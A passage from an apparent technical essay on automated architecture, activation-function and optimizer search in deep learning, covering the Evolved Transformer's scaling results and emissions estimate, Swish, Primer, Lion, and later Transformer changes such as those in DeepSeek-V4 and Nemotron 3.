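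Later training recipes for image recognition mostly use the simple methods. ConvNeXt, a hand-designed network from 2022, used RandAugment. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes random flips and crops as standard, and lists TrivialAugment among the best methods for accuracy and for robustness to damaged images. It also warns that TrivialAugment's strong distortions can make an image unrecognizable without changing its label, which makes the network overconfident.

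Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025), in *Sample-aware RandAugment*, observe that people training new kinds of architecture prefer search-free methods because they are easy to adopt. Their method keeps RandAugment's 14 operations and distorts an image more strongly when the network already classifies it confidently. It reached 78.31% accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50, only 0.24 points above TrivialAugment's result from four years earlier and within that result's margin of error.

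Researchers still use policy search in more specialized work. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) uses it to decide how to copy and paste small objects within training images, a task the standard list of operations was not designed for.

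## Searched Transformers and the test of scale, 2019–2022

The RandAugment experiments showed that an augmentation policy tuned on a small network can lose its advantage on a large one. The same can happen to architectures, and the best-documented case is a searched version of the Transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to search for a translation model better than the human-designed original.

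### A search that started from the Transformer

A translation Transformer has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. David So and colleagues used an algorithm to design one repeated cell for each, in a search space modelled on NASNet's. They made the space large enough to include the Transformer itself, about 7 × 10^115 designs in all. They deliberately did little to restrict it to good designs.

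They also placed the Transformer in the initial population, so that evolution had at least one strong design to copy and mutate from the start. The remaining problem was cost, since fully training one candidate took ten hours on a TPU chip. Smaller datasets and very short runs predicted the final quality too poorly to be useful. So and colleagues therefore gave longer training only to promising candidates:

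1. The program trains each of the first 5,000 candidates for 60,000 steps and scores it on held-out sentences.
2. It sets a hurdle at the average score of the current population. Each of the next 5,000 candidates trains for 60,000 steps, and those that clear the hurdle get another 60,000.
3. It sets a second hurdle at the average score of the designs that trained longest. Among the last 5,000 candidates, those that clear both hurdles get a further 120,000 steps.

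The Evolved Transformer search stopped training more than 13,000 of its 15,000 candidates within the first 60,000 steps. It used 979 million training steps in total, whereas training every candidate for the full 240,000 would have taken 3.6 billion. The team then trained the top 20 designs for 300,000 steps each and named the best one the Evolved Transformer. *Primer* (2021), a later search for language model architectures, also started from the Transformer and used hurdles to stop weak candidates early.

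Smaller searches with equal budgets tested how much hurdles and starting from the Transformer each contributed. The Transformer itself had a perplexity of 4.75. Searches that started from it reached 4.50 on average with hurdles and 4.53 to 4.61 without them. When the initial population was random, the best designs averaged 5.23, worse than the Transformer. With this budget, evolution improved the human design but did not find one as good from scratch.

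The experiments also gave early evidence that short trials can favor worse designs. A search that trained each candidate for 15,000 steps could test twice as many designs as one that used 30,000 steps, but it found slightly worse ones. Some designs, according to So and colleagues, are strong only early in training.

The finished network is still recognizably a Transformer. In the lower part of each cell, the search added parallel branches with convolutions up to 11 positions wide. It also added a gated linear unit, in which one set of numbers scales another, and the swish activation function. The upper part of each cell is almost unchanged.

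### Translation results at different sizes

So and colleagues compared the two architectures on English-to-German translation at five sizes, training each model 10 to 15 times.

| Weights, Transformer / Evolved | BLEU, Transformer | BLEU, Evolved | Gain in BLEU | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0M / 7.2M | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 11.6% |
| 45.8M / 47.9M | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 | 6.2% |
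| 61.1M / 64.1M | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| 124.8M / 131.2M | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 4.3% |
| 210.4M / 221.7M | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 2.7% |

The reduction in perplexity shrank with every increase in model size. The gain also shrank for two other language pairs, French and Czech, falling in both from 0.6 BLEU at about 60 million weights, the size used in the search, to 0.1 at about 210 million.

The searched design still had practical value, since with 131 million weights it slightly outperformed a Transformer with 210 million. David So and colleagues suggested that the largest models were overfitting and that widening the layers was a poor way to enlarge their design. Results from deeper versions of both architectures supported the point about widening. The Evolved Transformer scored 29.5 BLEU to the Transformer's 29.2, and its perplexity was 4.4% lower. Some of the shrinkage in its advantage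 therefore came from how the team had scaled it up.

A deep version also set a record of 29.8 BLEU, but a human-designed convolutional model had already reached 29.7. The record came from the best of three runs, which So and colleagues selected using validation data.

### The emissions estimate and its correction

The search soon became a standard example of wasteful research. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that it had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

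They had multiplied the search's 979 million steps by the time eight P100 GPUs needed for one step of the large Transformer, then assumed an average data centre and the average US electricity supply. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the search had trained a smaller model, which took 2.3 times less computation per step. It had also used batches of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, which reduced the work by another factor of eight. These corrections lowered the estimate 18.7-fold, to 15.2 tonnes. Accounting for Google's use of its own TPU chips in an efficient data centre lowered it further to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate.

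Patterson's team included all three developers of the Evolved Transformer, so it was not neutral. But the original paper confirms the main correction, since it states that each candidate trained on one chip with 4,096 tokens per batch. Strubell and colleagues' table also includes an estimate of 32,623 hours for a single TPU chip, almost identical to Patterson and colleagues' 32,633. The mistake was in the conversion to GPUs. The correction does not affect Strubell and colleagues' price for the TPU time, $44,000 to $147,000, or their complaint that the search had improved the translation record by only 0.1 BLEU.

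Patterson and colleagues also objected that the press had counted the search as part of training a single model, although people can reuse the design it finds. Google had used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, and Patterson's group credits the design with saving 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search emitted. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, and Meena's training used 232. By the payback condition, a compute multiplier of about 1.03 on that run alone would have saved as much electricity as the search used.

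Their estimate of the saving implies a multiplier of about 1.5. When they measured translation models less than a tenth of Meena's size, the Transformer used 40 kilowatt-hours and the Evolved Transformer used 30, a multiplier of 1.33. The claimed saving therefore assumes that the advantage did not shrink in a much larger model.

Searching for Transformer architectures soon became cheaper as well. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a method related to DARTS that cost about $1,250 per search. The design it found slightly outperformed the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons. By then, the cost of searching was a weak reason to leave the Transformer unchanged.

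### Retests in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of changes to the Transformer, but practitioners had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* by reimplementing many of the changes in one Google codebase. They trained most of the variants with the same settings and roughly the same number of weights or operations as a Transformer with 223 million weights. They trained each model on web text and then on three kinds of task, and trained a separate copy on English-to-German translation.

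Most changes to the Transformer did not meaningfully improve it. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Several other helpful changes had been developed in the codebase used for the tests, which suggests that gains can depend on details of the software.

The Evolved Transformer did no better than the original overall:

| Measure | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
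|---|---|---|
| Final loss on web text (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| WebQuestions (question answering) | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| XSum (summarization) | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU | 26.62 | 26.58 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 |

The searched Transformer did better than the standard one on two tasks but far worse on summarization. It no longer had its small lead on translation, the task used in the search. It also trained 12% more slowly, although it needed fewer operations.

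The shared training settings may have put the Evolved Transformer at a disadvantage. In the original study, So and colleagues found that it worked best with a different learning-rate schedule from the Transformer's, and they gave each model the schedule that suited it. Narang and colleagues used the Transformer's type of schedule for both. They argue that a useful change should not need special tuning. They also tried 25 other configurations of one weak design, the Universal Transformer, but only two improved it, and it still did not catch up with the Transformer. To check their code, they contacted the developers of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

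This test showed poor transfer between codebases and tasks, but it gave little evidence about scale because it kept model size fixed. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes, again with one recipe.

| Size (weights, Transformer / Evolved) | Loss, Transformer | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, Transformer | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
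|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16M / 19M) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60M / 79M) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (223M / 218M) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (738M / 1.0B) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.9B / 2.2B) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer scored slightly higher than the Transformer on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes and lower at the other three. Its XL version had fewer weights than the Transformer's, which may explain part of the difference. But its Large version had more weights than the Transformer's and needed 44% more operations, and still had a slightly higher loss. Tay and colleagues also fitted a line relating performance to computation for each architecture. The Transformer's line had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer.

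The task had changed as well as the size, since these models learned from web text instead of translations. The change of task alone cannot explain the result, because the searched design was competitive on the same task when it was small. The shared recipe and the method of scaling up the models may again have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the XL models were about the size of Meena, and if their results carry over to it, the search saved Meena little or nothing.

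Tay and colleagues concluded that new architectures are a risky choice for an expensive training run. They suggested this may be why the leading language models of the time stayed close to the original Transformer.

### Why small-scale rankings fail

As a model and its training run grow, its loss tends to fall along a predictable curve towards a floor that no model can go below. Suppose that the excess loss, the part above the floor, depends on computation $C$ as follows for two designs:

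$$L_A(C) = C^{-0.10}, \qquad L_B(C) = 0.96\, C^{-0.09}$$

Here $C$ is measured in multiples of the proxy run, so $C = 1$ is one trial during the search. At that size A has an excess loss of 1 and B has 0.96, and A would need 1.5 times as much computation to match B. The search picks B. But A improves faster, and the curves cross where

$$C^{-0.10} = 0.96\, C^{-0.09} \;\Rightarrow\; C^{0.01} = \frac{1}{0.96} \;\Rightarrow\; C = 0.96^{-100} \approx 59$$

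A is better once computation exceeds about 59 times the proxy's. At $C = 10{,}000$, A's excess loss is 0.398 and B's is 0.419, so A reaches B's loss with 40% less computation. The search chose the worse design for large models even though it measured both correctly.

A factor of 59 is small compared with the gaps that occur in practice. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, Meena's training took about 580,000 times as much computation as the average candidate in the Evolved Transformer search. At that ratio, B's excess loss would be almost 10% higher than A's.

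One design can improve more slowly with scale than another for several reasons. Convolutions build in the assumption that neighbouring words matter most, which plausibly helps a small model more than a large one that can learn such patterns from data. The best training settings also change with model size, so settings tuned on small models may suit one design less well at larger sizes. The measured gains of some new optimizers also shrink as models grow.

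### Fitting curves during the search

One remedy is to train every candidate at several sizes, fit a curve to its losses, and rank the designs by predicted loss at the target size. In the example, noise-free runs at $C = 1$ and $C = 16$ would reveal A's advantage. But the two runs together take 17 times as much compute as a single trial, so enough compute to try 15,000 candidates once would cover only about 880.

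Random variation between runs makes the remedy less reliable. Narang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.005 in their baseline's loss early in training, which would be 1% of an excess loss of 0.5. With 1% noise in every run, extrapolating from $C = 1$ and $C = 16$ to $C = 10{,}000$ gives an error of about 5.7% in comparing A and B. The true gap is only about 5%, so the search would still choose B nearly one time in five. Using $C = 256$ for the larger run would cut this to about one time in 50, but the same budget would then cover only 58 candidates.

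Choosing among many candidates makes the problem worse. With runs at $C = 1$ and $C = 16$, the winner among 1,000 equally good designs would on average appear about 13% better than it was, four times the exaggeration from single scores with the same noise. A search could save computation by fitting curves only for its finalists, but a design like A might never become a finalist.

Curve fitting also requires the curves to have a known shape. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) gives some support for this assumption, reporting that the same set of laws holds across architectures and datasets. But the exponents change with factors such as the training algorithm and regularization, so a search would have to measure them for its own training setup.

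More recently, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a simpler check at two sizes, without fitting curves. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, they trained a baseline and 19 modified Transformers, each with 1.2 billion weights. After correction for the number of tests, only two modifications beat the baseline on a set of 12 language tasks. One of them, HybridNorm, which changes where normalization takes place, then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights with the same recipe. Nothing in its results at the smaller size pointed to this failure, and a smooth curve fitted to them would not have predicted it.

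The seven promising modifications that completed training at the larger size all stayed ahead of the baseline, unlike the Evolved Transformer. Their order changed, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes. This is weak evidence of crossing curves, because many of the differences at 1.2 billion weights were small enough to be noise.

Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be the wrong quantity to extrapolate. One modification replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which scores each position independently of the others. The modified model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy on the 12 tasks was 16 percentage points lower.

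## Searched components that entered standard use

The Evolved Transformer did not displace the original Transformer, but one part its search selected, the swish activation function, is now standard in large language models. Swish came from an earlier search. In 2017 most networks used a simpler activation function, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Swish and SwiGLU

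Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a better activation function by combining simple functions. Their basic unit takes two copies of a number $x$, applies a one-input function to each, and merges the results with a two-input function. They listed 25 one-input functions, such as squares and sines, and ten two-input functions, such as sums and products. One unit allows at most 6,250 formulas, few enough to try them all. Chains of several units allow about 10^12, so a controller like Zoph and Le's chose the parts for those. They scored each formula by training a small image classifier with it for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

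Short formulas did better than complicated ones. After retesting eight of the best on three larger networks, Ramachandran and colleagues chose

$$f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and named it Swish. The number $\beta$ is either fixed at 1 or learned during training. With $\beta = 1$, an input of 3 gives 2.86, −1 gives −0.27 and −5 gives −0.03, so Swish is close to ReLU but has a smooth dip just below zero. On ImageNet it raised the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, from 72.0% to 74.2%. Inception-v4, a much larger one, gained only 0.1 points and did slightly better with softplus, an older human-designed function.

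Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with $\beta = 1$ is the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), which Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had proposed for reinforcement learning in February 2017, eight months before Swish. GELU, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel designed in 2016, has almost the same shape. The search space also contained most of the formula, because one of its ten two-input functions was $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$, which becomes Swish when both inputs are $x$. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) nevertheless lists Swish as the first activation function to come from an automated search. Later searches had mixed results. *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023) describes a genetic algorithm whose functions did not outperform two hand-designed ones.

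Language models mostly use Swish inside a larger layer called SwiGLU. In the original Transformer, the feed-forward block multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies ReLU and multiplies by a second matrix. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's designers, combined Swish with the gated linear unit, a human design from 2016:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = W_2 \big( \text{Swish}(W x) \odot V x \big)$$

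Here $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so the Swish branch scales each entry of $Vx$. Because the third matrix adds weights, designers usually compensate by making the block's inner layer a third narrower. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models use SwiGLU.

In SwiGLU, the gate seems to matter more than Swish, the activation function found by search. In Shazeer's tests, Swish without the gate was no better than ReLU, and a gated layer with GELU did about as well as SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use the gated GELU layer.

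### Primer and squared ReLU

In *Primer* (2021), a Google team that again included David So and Quoc Le searched at a lower level, over programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. Of random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search had to start from the Transformer.

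The search scored each candidate by its perplexity at the end of a fixed training budget. A change that slowed each step could still improve the score if it sufficiently reduced the number of steps needed. The target budget was 24 hours on a TPU v2 chip, but shorter runs and early stopping cut the average to 1.1 hours. Testing about 25,000 candidates therefore took roughly 27,500 chip-hours.

The winning program contained many changes, which the team tested separately in two codebases. Some had no effect, such as multiplying intermediate values by −1.12. Sharing weights between two parts of attention generally hurt performance, and a much wider feed-forward block helped small models more than large ones. Two changes gave most of the gain:

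- Squared ReLU replaces $\max(0, x)$ in the feed-forward block with $\max(0, x)^2$. An input of 3 becomes 9, and an input of 0.5 becomes 0.25.
- A short convolution follows each of the three projections in attention. These projections produce the queries and keys that attention compares, and the values it draws on. The convolution mixes each number in a projection with the corresponding numbers at the two preceding positions.

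The team reported that Primer, with 537 million weights, matched the final perplexity of Google's T5 architecture with 4.2 times less computation. With 1.9 billion weights, the largest size tested, it needed a third of the computation to match a Transformer with GELU.

Primer's 4.2-fold speedup depends heavily on the baseline. A Transformer with SwiGLU and a newer form of normalization reached the original Transformer's final perplexity in 4,600 chip-hours instead of 15,700, while Primer needed 3,800. Known improvements therefore gave a speedup of about 3.4 times, and Primer was about 1.2 times faster again. Its advantage over the improved Transformer grew to 2 times when that model trained for the full million steps. The Primer paper warns that training a fixed-size baseline for longer than is efficient can inflate such figures, because the baseline's improvement slows. The experiments used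 T5's published settings so that the training length would not be picked to favour Primer. The comparison at 1.9 billion weights did not include the improved Transformer.

Even a multiplier of 2 would save about 8,000 chip-hours on each full training run of the 537-million-weight model, so about four runs would save as much compute as the search used.

NVIDIA adopted squared ReLU for its Nemotron-4 models in 2024 and kept it in the later Nemotron-H family, but SwiGLU remains more common. The convolution is rare in standard Transformers. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention, has a short convolution in the same place, but other earlier sequence models also used short convolutions.

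### Formulas for optimizers

The same approach can produce optimizers as formulas, which are easy to read and to reuse on larger models, whereas a network that outputs weight updates is hard to interpret. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) had a controller write update rules from ingredients such as the gradient $g$, its running average $m$, and Adam's complete update. They tested each rule by training a two-layer image network for five passes through the data. A search took less than a day on 100 ordinary processors.

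Many of the best rules contained $\text{sign}(g) \cdot \text{sign}(m)$, which is 1 if the current gradient agrees in direction with its recent average and −1 if it doesn't. Two of them received names:

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1 + \text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

When the signs agree, PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 and AddSign doubles it. When they disagree, PowerSign multiplies it by 0.37 and AddSign leaves the weight unchanged.

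On a larger CIFAR-10 network, both rules beat common optimizers when the learning rate stayed constant. With a decaying learning rate, the usual practice, they only matched plain gradient descent, at about 95.3% accuracy. Bello and colleagues report a gain of 0.5 BLEU over Adam in translation, but Adam did better on Penn Treebank. In a 2023 test on vision Transformers, both rules were more than a percentage point less accurate than AdamW. They had a minor use in *Optimizer Amalgamation* (2022), which trained a learned optimizer from six others, including these two.

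Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to remove all human ideas from the search space. Evolution started from programs with three empty parts, for setting up variables, making predictions and learning from errors. It could insert any of 65 mathematical operations, nearly all at high-school level, which did not include gradients or network layers. Good programs were so rare that random search found an acceptable method for simple linear regression only once in ten million tries.

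Evolution rediscovered a two-layer network and the procedure for computing its gradients, although Real and colleagues had restricted the operations in this experiment to those such a network needs. With the full set of operations, the best evolved program classified pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a tuned two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, normalized its gradients and accumulated weights over training, all of which resemble techniques researchers already used. It was far from competitive with modern networks because the programs could not express convolution. The researchers also had to clean up its code by hand before they could interpret it.

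### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, gave up the empty start. They began with AdamW, written as a short program, and let evolution insert, delete or alter lines using 45 mathematical functions. Starting from scratch would have been hopeless, since the best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. The result was Lion, which makes three calculations at each step:

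$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

1. The first line blends the stored average of past gradients, $m_{t-1}$, with the current gradient. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9, so the current gradient counts for a tenth.
2. The second line keeps only the sign of the blend. Every weight moves by the same amount, the learning rate $\eta_t$, apart from AdamW's weight decay.
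3. The third line updates the stored average. By default $\beta_2$ is 0.99, so this average changes more slowly than the blend.

Suppose a weight's stored average is 0.02 and its new gradient is −0.1. The blend is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.008, which is positive, so the weight still goes down, as it would under the older gradients alone. If the new gradient were −0.5, the blend would be −0.032 and the weight would go up by the same distance. The stored average stays positive in both cases.

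Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Its steps are usually larger, so it needs a smaller learning rate and a larger weight decay coefficient $\lambda$.

One search ran for three days on 100 TPU v2 chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Many were equivalent to earlier ones, so the system trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Repeating the search brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites this number of evaluations as a sign of inefficiency, particularly for reinforcement learning, where each evaluation also requires simulating an environment.

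Each trial took at most about 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many searches, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on a task 500 times larger had begun to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program had to beat the baseline at ten times the original size before they tried it at a hundred times.

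People then edited the program considerably. Software cut the raw program from 21 lines to 12 by removing those that did not affect the result, and the published version has six. The team deleted two operations that made no difference to quality and recognized that three other lines together computed a sign. They also merged two averaging steps with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1 into one with a constant of 0.99. The unrounded constants would give about 0.998, so this default is partly a human choice.

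On ImageNet, Lion raised a vision Transformer's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, but only from 80.1% to 80.8% with strong data augmentation. In pretraining on a much larger image collection, it reduced the computation needed by up to a factor of five. It helped language models much less. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The Lion-trained models had slightly higher average scores on language tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

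Google has used Lion in its production model for predicting clicks on search advertisements. In 2025 comparisons on language models, Lion generally performed close to AdamW and worse than Muon and SOAP, two human-designed optimizers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) still treats AdamW as the reference and warns that claimed gains over it may shrink with fairer tuning or larger models. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes RLion, a hand-made revision that replaces Lion's abrupt sign function with a smoother one because the original can prevent some models from converging.

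### Discovery or rediscovery

Supporters of automated search can reasonably count these components, which human designers adopted, as successes. A formula is easier to adopt than an architecture because an engineer can add it with one line of code and remove it again to measure its effect. Unlike whole searched architectures, Swish has worked at large scale and become widely used, as part of SwiGLU.

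The argument that search rediscovered existing work is also strongest for Swish. Others had already published the formula, and practitioners would probably have used GELU instead. The search still gave them a reason to try Swish, because Ramachandran and colleagues compared it with seven other functions on a range of large models.

Squared ReLU is a better example of discovery. Researchers had studied similar functions, but four years after the Transformer appeared, the Primer team knew of no earlier evidence that they helped Transformers. Someone could have found the benefit by testing a few dozen activation functions by hand, without searching over whole programs, but apparently nobody had.

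Lion is arguably the most novel of the three components. Its closest human-designed relative, signSGD, also uses only signs, but Lion has two separate averaging constants. With a single constant, its accuracy on the vision Transformers fell below AdamW's. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, although that search kept Adam's scaling terms and tested candidates for only 500 steps. Lion is still the least used of the three in language models. Swish is the most used, although it is the least original.

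The search that produced Lion could not have found Muon, the optimizer now gaining on AdamW, because Muon works by repeatedly multiplying matrices, an operation the search did not include. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured methods similar to existing ones and lacked the functions needed for more advanced optimizers such as Shampoo.

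## The research community as a search process

Muon emerged from public contests to train small networks as fast as possible. These contests work much like an automated search, except that people propose the changes. The whole field arguably works the same way, with thousands of researchers proposing variants, publishing them, and keeping those that others can reproduce. If so, architecture search was competing with a larger search that had begun decades earlier.

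### Proposal, evaluation, selection and memory

Any search has to propose candidates, evaluate them, select some and record the results. An evolutionary search proposes random changes, whereas researchers usually have a reason for what they try, so fewer of their proposals are hopeless.

Evaluation in the community is less uniform than in an automated search. A research group tests its idea on whatever hardware it has, other groups may retest it on larger models, and a few companies finally train a full-size model with it. These stages resemble the hurdles in the Evolved Transformer search, except that the search used only small models. Selection happens when the developers of a new model decide which parts of earlier models to keep. The community's memory consists of papers, code and trained models that anyone can build on.

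The analogy fails in several places. The community has no single score to optimize, and groups test their ideas with different code and training recipes. Failed ideas are rarely published, so other groups repeat them. But researchers can work out why a design failed and add an operation that nobody had listed, whereas Lion's search could not leave the space people wrote for it. The two searches also overlap. Human designers adopted squared ReLU after Primer's search found it, so a good component found by automated search strengthens the designs that the next search has to beat.

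There is no good estimate of the community's total computation, but it was probably far more than any automated search used. The argument could therefore explain why automated search lost without showing that the method is worse. A fair comparison would give the community and automated search the same amount of computation.

### Changes to the Transformer since 2017

The community's search has replaced much of the original Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) lists pre-normalization, RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings and SwiGLU among the standard choices in a modern Transformer.

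Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size. The 2017 design normalized after adding each block's output to its input. Pre-normalization applies it to the block's input instead:

$$x_{l+1} = \text{Norm}\big(x_l + F(x_l)\big) \quad \rightarrow \quad x_{l+1} = x_l + F\big(\text{Norm}(x_l)\big)$$

Here $F$ is an attention or feed-forward block. In the second version, $x_l$ passes from layer to layer without rescaling, which makes deep networks easier to train. RMSNorm, from 2019, simplifies the normalization itself. It only divides the numbers by their root mean square, while the original method subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation.

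Attention also needs to know the order of the words. The 2017 design added a pattern of sine waves to the input. Rotary positions, from 2021, instead rotate each query $q$ and key $k$ by an angle proportional to its position. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score that compares them is

$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k)$$

so it depends only on the distance between the two positions. Words at positions 7 and 10 get the same score as identical words at 107 and 110.

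Later changes mostly reduced the resources needed to run models. In the original design, attention has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed that all heads share one set, which shrinks the key-value cache. Grouped-query attention, introduced in 2023, is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Nano as having 32 heads in two such groups, which makes the cache 16 times smaller than if each head had its own keys and values.

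A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more weights without using them all for every token.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3

Two open model families from 2025 and 2026 combine these changes and make further ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its models keep the Transformer architecture, but most of the original parts have changed.

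| Part | Transformer, 2017 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder and decoder, six layers each | One stack of 61 layers |
| Attention | Over single positions | Over compressed groups of tokens, plus the latest 128 tokens |
| Positions | Sine waves added to the input | Rotary, on 64 of each head's 512 dimensions |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward block | One, with ReLU | 384 routed experts and one shared expert, with SwiGLU |
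| Links between layers | One residual stream | Four streams, mixed at each layer |
| Optimizer | Adam | Muon, with AdamW for some parts |

The router picks six experts for each token, so only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights are active at a time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses two kinds of compressed attention in alternating layers. The first merges every four tokens into one cache entry. A small scoring network then picks the 1,024 most relevant entries, and attention reads only those. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and attention reads every entry. For a text of a million tokens, this leaves about 250,000 entries in the first kind of layer and 7,800 in the second.

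DeepSeek reports that the cache takes about 2% of the memory of a common form of grouped-query attention, and the published settings are consistent with this. With eight groups of 128 dimensions, grouped-query attention stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. Each entry in DeepSeek's cache has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value, which works out to 128 numbers per token in one kind of layer and 4 in the other. The average of 66 is 3.2% of 2,048, and storing most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 explains most of the gap between 3.2% and 2%.

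Hyper-connections show how people can repair a failed candidate. Researchers outside DeepSeek proposed these connections, which carry several copies of the signal between layers and mix them with a learned matrix. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many such layers. If mixing amplified the signal by 5% at each of 61 layers, the signal would grow about 20-fold. DeepSeek therefore required the entries of each matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Such a matrix cannot amplify the signal, and neither can a product of several. A search program given only the results of the failed runs would probably have discarded the idea.

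NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models depart further from the original. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), they consist mainly of mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba-2 layers, with only a few attention layers. Mamba-2 is a state-space layer, which updates a fixed-size summary as it processes the text, so its memory use does not grow with length. These layers partly restore the recurrence that the 2017 design removed, in a form that still allows parallel training. The few attention layers let any position draw information directly from any other. Nemotron 3 Nano has no position signal, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), presumably because Mamba-2 layers process tokens in order. The largest version, with 550 billion weights, generates text five times as fast as other leading open models at equal accuracy, according to NVIDIA's own measurements in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

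Both families keep the stack of blocks from 2017, which alternately mix information between positions and process each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running signal. Both families also keep attention, with its queries, keys and values, though Nemotron 3 uses it sparingly. The leading closed models may differ, since their developers rarely publish the architecture.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

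For most of these changes, there is no clear record of what people tried and how much each change helped. The NanoGPT speedrun provides one on a small scale. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invites anyone to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. The initial time to beat was 45 minutes, from a run by Andrej Karpathy. Contestants may change almost anything except the data, but they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

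| Date | Minutes | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline, with 124 million weights |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Squared ReLU, normalized queries and keys, new starting weights |
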